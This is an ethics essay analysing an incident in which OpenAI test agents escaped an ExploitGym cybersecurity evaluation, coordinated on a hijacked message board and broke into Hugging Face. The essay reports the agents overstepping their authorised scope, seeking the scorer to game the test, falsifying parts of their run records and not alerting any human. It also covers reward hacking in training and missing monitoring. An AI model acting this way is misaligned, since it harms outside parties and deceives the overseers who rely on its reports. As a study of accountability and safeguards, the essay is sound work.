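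| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym test, and set off a security alert | Responders traced the alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes that the agents had used |
| 7–8 July | Found new routes and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |

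The staff showed concern in July by taking the service offline, repairing it and telling its maker about the flaw that the agents had used. But they restarted the tests two days later without dealing with the agents' habit of looking for flaws. OpenAI says its leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not grasp its importance. The people who investigated the June alert did know that agents were using the service as a message board, so the company had this knowledge but had not passed it to those who needed it.

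OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response. The most important sign was recognizable at the time, because by 7 July the company knew that agents in this same test had taken over one of its own systems. Nobody could have confidently predicted that Hugging Face would be the next victim, but a careful person would have foreseen that agents might get out and break into something else.

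The agents also recognised the limits of their task. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the samples Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. These notes don't make the agents blameworthy, but they rule out unclear instructions as an explanation.

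The three moral theories can be applied to OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. Suppose the evidence on 7 July suggested a one-in-ten chance of an intrusion that would cost outsiders $10 million. A consequentialist would say OpenAI should have waited if the delay cost less than $1 million. A defender of double effect would ask whether the company took due care and had a good enough reason to impose the risk. A follower of Scanlon would ask whether anything justified exposing strangers to that risk, however public-spirited the staff's motives were. The last two would probably require a longer delay than the consequentialist, because the strangers bore the risk and OpenAI got the results. All three would condemn the restart if OpenAI could have found out what the agents were doing by waiting a few more days.

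### A break-in as a means

OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face similarly concluded that the whole intrusion was, for the agent, an attempt to cheat the test (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

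To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that entered the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Access to more systems and keys in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
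| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 to find solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels of motive closely, and old records could have served either purpose. But the agents needed Hugging Face's private data in both cases.

To tell a means from a side effect, we can imagine that the outcome would have happened anyway and ask whether the agents would still have acted. If they had already had the scorer's code and the solutions, most would have had no reason to break in. If Hugging Face had already been planning to rebuild its machines, the agents would still have broken in. Access to the private data was therefore a means, and the work of rebuilding was a side effect. This holds even for the agents whose hopes were vague, since a burglar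 who breaks into a house to see what is there also uses the break-in as a means.

It is less obvious whether Hugging Face's loss of privacy was a means or only close to one. A lenient judge could say that the agents needed only information, and that it would have served them just as well if Hugging Face had handed it over. That excuse fails on FitzPatrick's account, because a stranger reading your private files is itself a loss of privacy, not just a cause of one. Quinn's account gives the same result more directly, because the agents deliberately used the company's systems and data for their own purpose and would have gained nothing from the attack if the company had not existed.

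A defender of double effect would therefore condemn the agents' plan for its means alone. A follower of Scanlon would reach the same verdict without examining the plan, because the rule against breaking into other people's computers has no exception for passing a test. The consequentialist has the easiest case, because the intrusion was useless. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't submit it, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face.

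If the agents had found something valuable there, such as a flaw that threatened thousands of hospitals, the consequentialist might have judged the intrusion differently. The other two would still have asked why nobody sought Hugging Face's permission.

OpenAI wanted to measure how dangerous its models were, and it would have learned that just as well if no agent had left the test, so the intrusion was a side effect of OpenAI's own plan. The company resembles a manager who can't rule out that her agent will choose a harmful method, rather than one who is counting on it. Whether OpenAI can justify the side effect depends on what else it could have done.

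### What else the agents and OpenAI could have done

In OpenAI's own tests, no model has ever produced a correct answer to any of 198 tasks, which make up 22% of the 898 total. These 198 tasks account for 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym estimates that an even larger share of all the tasks, 30% to 40%, cannot be solved in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task could still stop or report that it was stuck, and it would lose only a mark on a test.

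Very few agents took either course. Wijk and colleagues describe one that noticed another agent was probably uploading malicious files to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and declined to join the attack. A second agent had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither because of the ethical risk, but went on using its stolen access in other ways.

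In a third case, an agent found that it could send email from the machine it had taken over. It considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears, from its name, to be the one that had found the exposed keys and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. The agents could therefore recognise and even enforce some limits, but they did so very selectively.

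None of the agents alerted a human. A search of the records found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and one noted there was no user to tell. None of these agents looked for a way to report what it had seen. OpenAI could have provided an obvious way to report, and given credit for a well-supported report that a task was impossible.

OpenAI had other precautions available:

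- **Monitoring.** OpenAI was already using other models to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had not extended this to most research tests. It says the monitoring it now has would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.
- **Instructions.** In early experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test.
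- **Choice of tasks.** The company could have set aside the tasks that no model had solved until somebody had checked them.

These figures come from OpenAI, which had a reason to show that its products are safer than its experiments. The first precaution hardly affects what the test measures, but the last has a real drawback, because a task that no earlier model has solved may be needed to measure a stronger one.

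Under all three theories, the agents' conduct was unnecessary, since almost any harm to a stranger outweighs a mark on a test. The theories could differ on how much OpenAI had to give up to protect outsiders. A consequentialist might accept some risk to them if the test helped prevent worse attacks later. Someone who accepts Walzer's version of double effect would expect OpenAI to bear more of the burden itself, by testing more slowly or paying for closer supervision. On Scanlon's approach, the value of testing could justify some risk, but only if the company had kept that risk as small as it reasonably could. None of the theories could justify leaving out monitoring that the company already knew how to do.

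### One company in every role

OpenAI was both developer and operator, with no separate customer, so nobody else could have chosen the goal, the model or the safeguards.

OpenAI's choices as a developer made the intrusion more likely. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. But although the company didn't want this behaviour, its training had sometimes rewarded actions of the same kind. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a post but had no control for it. It took over part of its own computer to do it, and was rewarded again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research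 model.

As operator, OpenAI gave these unusually persistent agents very long runs, connected them to a shared service and switched off safeguards. It had a reason for each choice, but together the choices left thousands of agents with difficult or impossible tasks, plenty of time and a possible way out.

It would be unfair to put most of the blame on whoever was on call in June. They advised that one run did not have to stop, and they apparently had no rule for when it should. OpenAI has since begun to write such rules and to decide who may halt a test. That it needed to do so suggests the organisation was at fault, although a manager who understood the June alert and still approved the restart would also be personally to blame.

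Other parties contributed but don't deserve much blame. The maker of the shared service had left flaws in it, some users had exposed their keys, and Hugging Face's servers had weaknesses. Hugging Face says the people who maintain ExploitGym had no part in running the test. Any of them might have prevented the intrusion by being more careful, but only OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing since May.

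A defender of double effect would blame OpenAI for failing to take care, not for intending harm. A follower of Scanlon would agree, and might add that the decision to restart shows how little weight the company gave to strangers' security. A consequentialist would assign blame where it does most to prevent another intrusion, and so would also blame OpenAI, because it is the party that can change the training, the tests and the rules for stopping them.

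### Seven hundred copies

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the message board. Of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

One agent got Hugging Face's servers to run its commands and then coordinated much of what followed. Investigators identified eleven main coordinators, and many other agents worked on particular parts of the attack. An interactive chart by Wijk and colleagues separates agents that had only read the board, agents that had written on it, and agents that took part in the attack. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never took part, but many of them may have finished their runs before the attack started, so we can't count them as having refused.

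If the agents had been people, we would blame the coordinators most and those who only read the messages least, although readers who understood what was happening and told nobody would deserve some blame. A defender of double effect would separate the agents that worked towards the break-in from those that posted something harmless that others later used. A follower of Scanlon would ask what each agent did and what it had reason to expect, not what it hoped to achieve. A consequentialist would ask which agents' absence would have changed the outcome.

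For most of the agents, stopping alone would not have changed the outcome. Other agents quickly reproduced the first way in, so if the agent that discovered it had stopped there, another could have carried on. Measured one at a time, the agents would score close to zero, as the fishermen did. They would score much higher as a group, because they could have coordinated on stopping with almost no effort. They had already agreed on signals for "hold" and "veto", and at least one agent had obeyed a veto.

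But it makes little sense to divide that group score among 700 agents when nearly all were copies of one model. Which copy became a coordinator probably depended largely on the task it received, when it started and how long it could run. If OpenAI had launched twice as many copies and 1,400 had joined, each copy's share would have halved, but neither the model nor the company's decision would have been any better. The blame stays with the people and the organisation that trained the model and launched the copies.

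The differences between copies are still useful as evidence about the model. One copy refused outright while about 700 took part, which suggests that the model refuses very rarely in this situation, but doesn't show that the copy that refused was virtuous. Researchers could replay the moment when that copy declined, change the messages it had read and see what makes refusal more common. They could start with messages about other agents attacking, since several agents treated this as a reason to join. This use of the evidence is compatible with all three theories because it doesn't depend on how blame works.

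### Telling Hugging Face and making amends

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity. On 20 July it found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and told the company that OpenAI's agents were probably the intruders.

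OpenAI therefore notified Hugging Face within about a day of the alert, far sooner than in the Medicare case. But by then nine days had passed since the agents first got in. During that time Hugging Face had to investigate an attacker it couldn't identify, and it told the public that it didn't know which model was involved. The first commercial models it tried also refused to analyse the attack records, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. If OpenAI had been watching its agents, it could have stopped them and spared Hugging Face much of this work.

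OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, under a headline saying the two companies were partnering to address a security incident. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the announcement publicity first and an admission of fault second, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. His criticism is fair with regard to the headline, because "partnering" poorly describes OpenAI's relationship with a company it had just broken into.

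A full explanation took longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI said it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, and did so on 26 August, the same day Wijk and colleagues published their findings. In the meantime, OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the research model.

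Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for several remedies after meeting OpenAI's executives. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that these included releasing the hack's details for others in the industry to study, and $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against such attacks. The two August reports provided much of the detail he had asked for.

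The computing power is harder to judge as compensation, since Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses. Defenders of double effect and followers of Scanlon can both hold that OpenAI wronged Hugging Face through carelessness and so owes it at least the cost of the clean-up. If that cost was much less than $100 million, the rest would need another justification, such as helping to protect everyone whom such agents endanger. A consequentialist could start from that justification, but would then ask whether another recipient, such as a small organisation with no security team, might gain more from the money. All three can agree on the warning, the explanation and the cost of the repairs. They can also agree that OpenAI owes something to the users whose private files its agents took, since neither the details nor the computing power would do much for them directly.

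### The limits of the evidence

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with them. They were to examine events between 26 June and 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover the signs in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

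OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published, and it let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the attack. Many records have gaps, and some end early. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

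The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one summary, it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The counts of motives, refusals and thoughts of alerting a human all depend on this kind of analysis, so more agents may have declined to take part than the one Wijk and colleagues describe, and more may have tried to deceive people.

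The size of the intrusion is more certain, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own evidence. The case against the restart on 7 July rests mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff saw and did. The company had little reason to invent facts that count against it, but it chose which ones to publish. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues' task did not include confirming the company's report.
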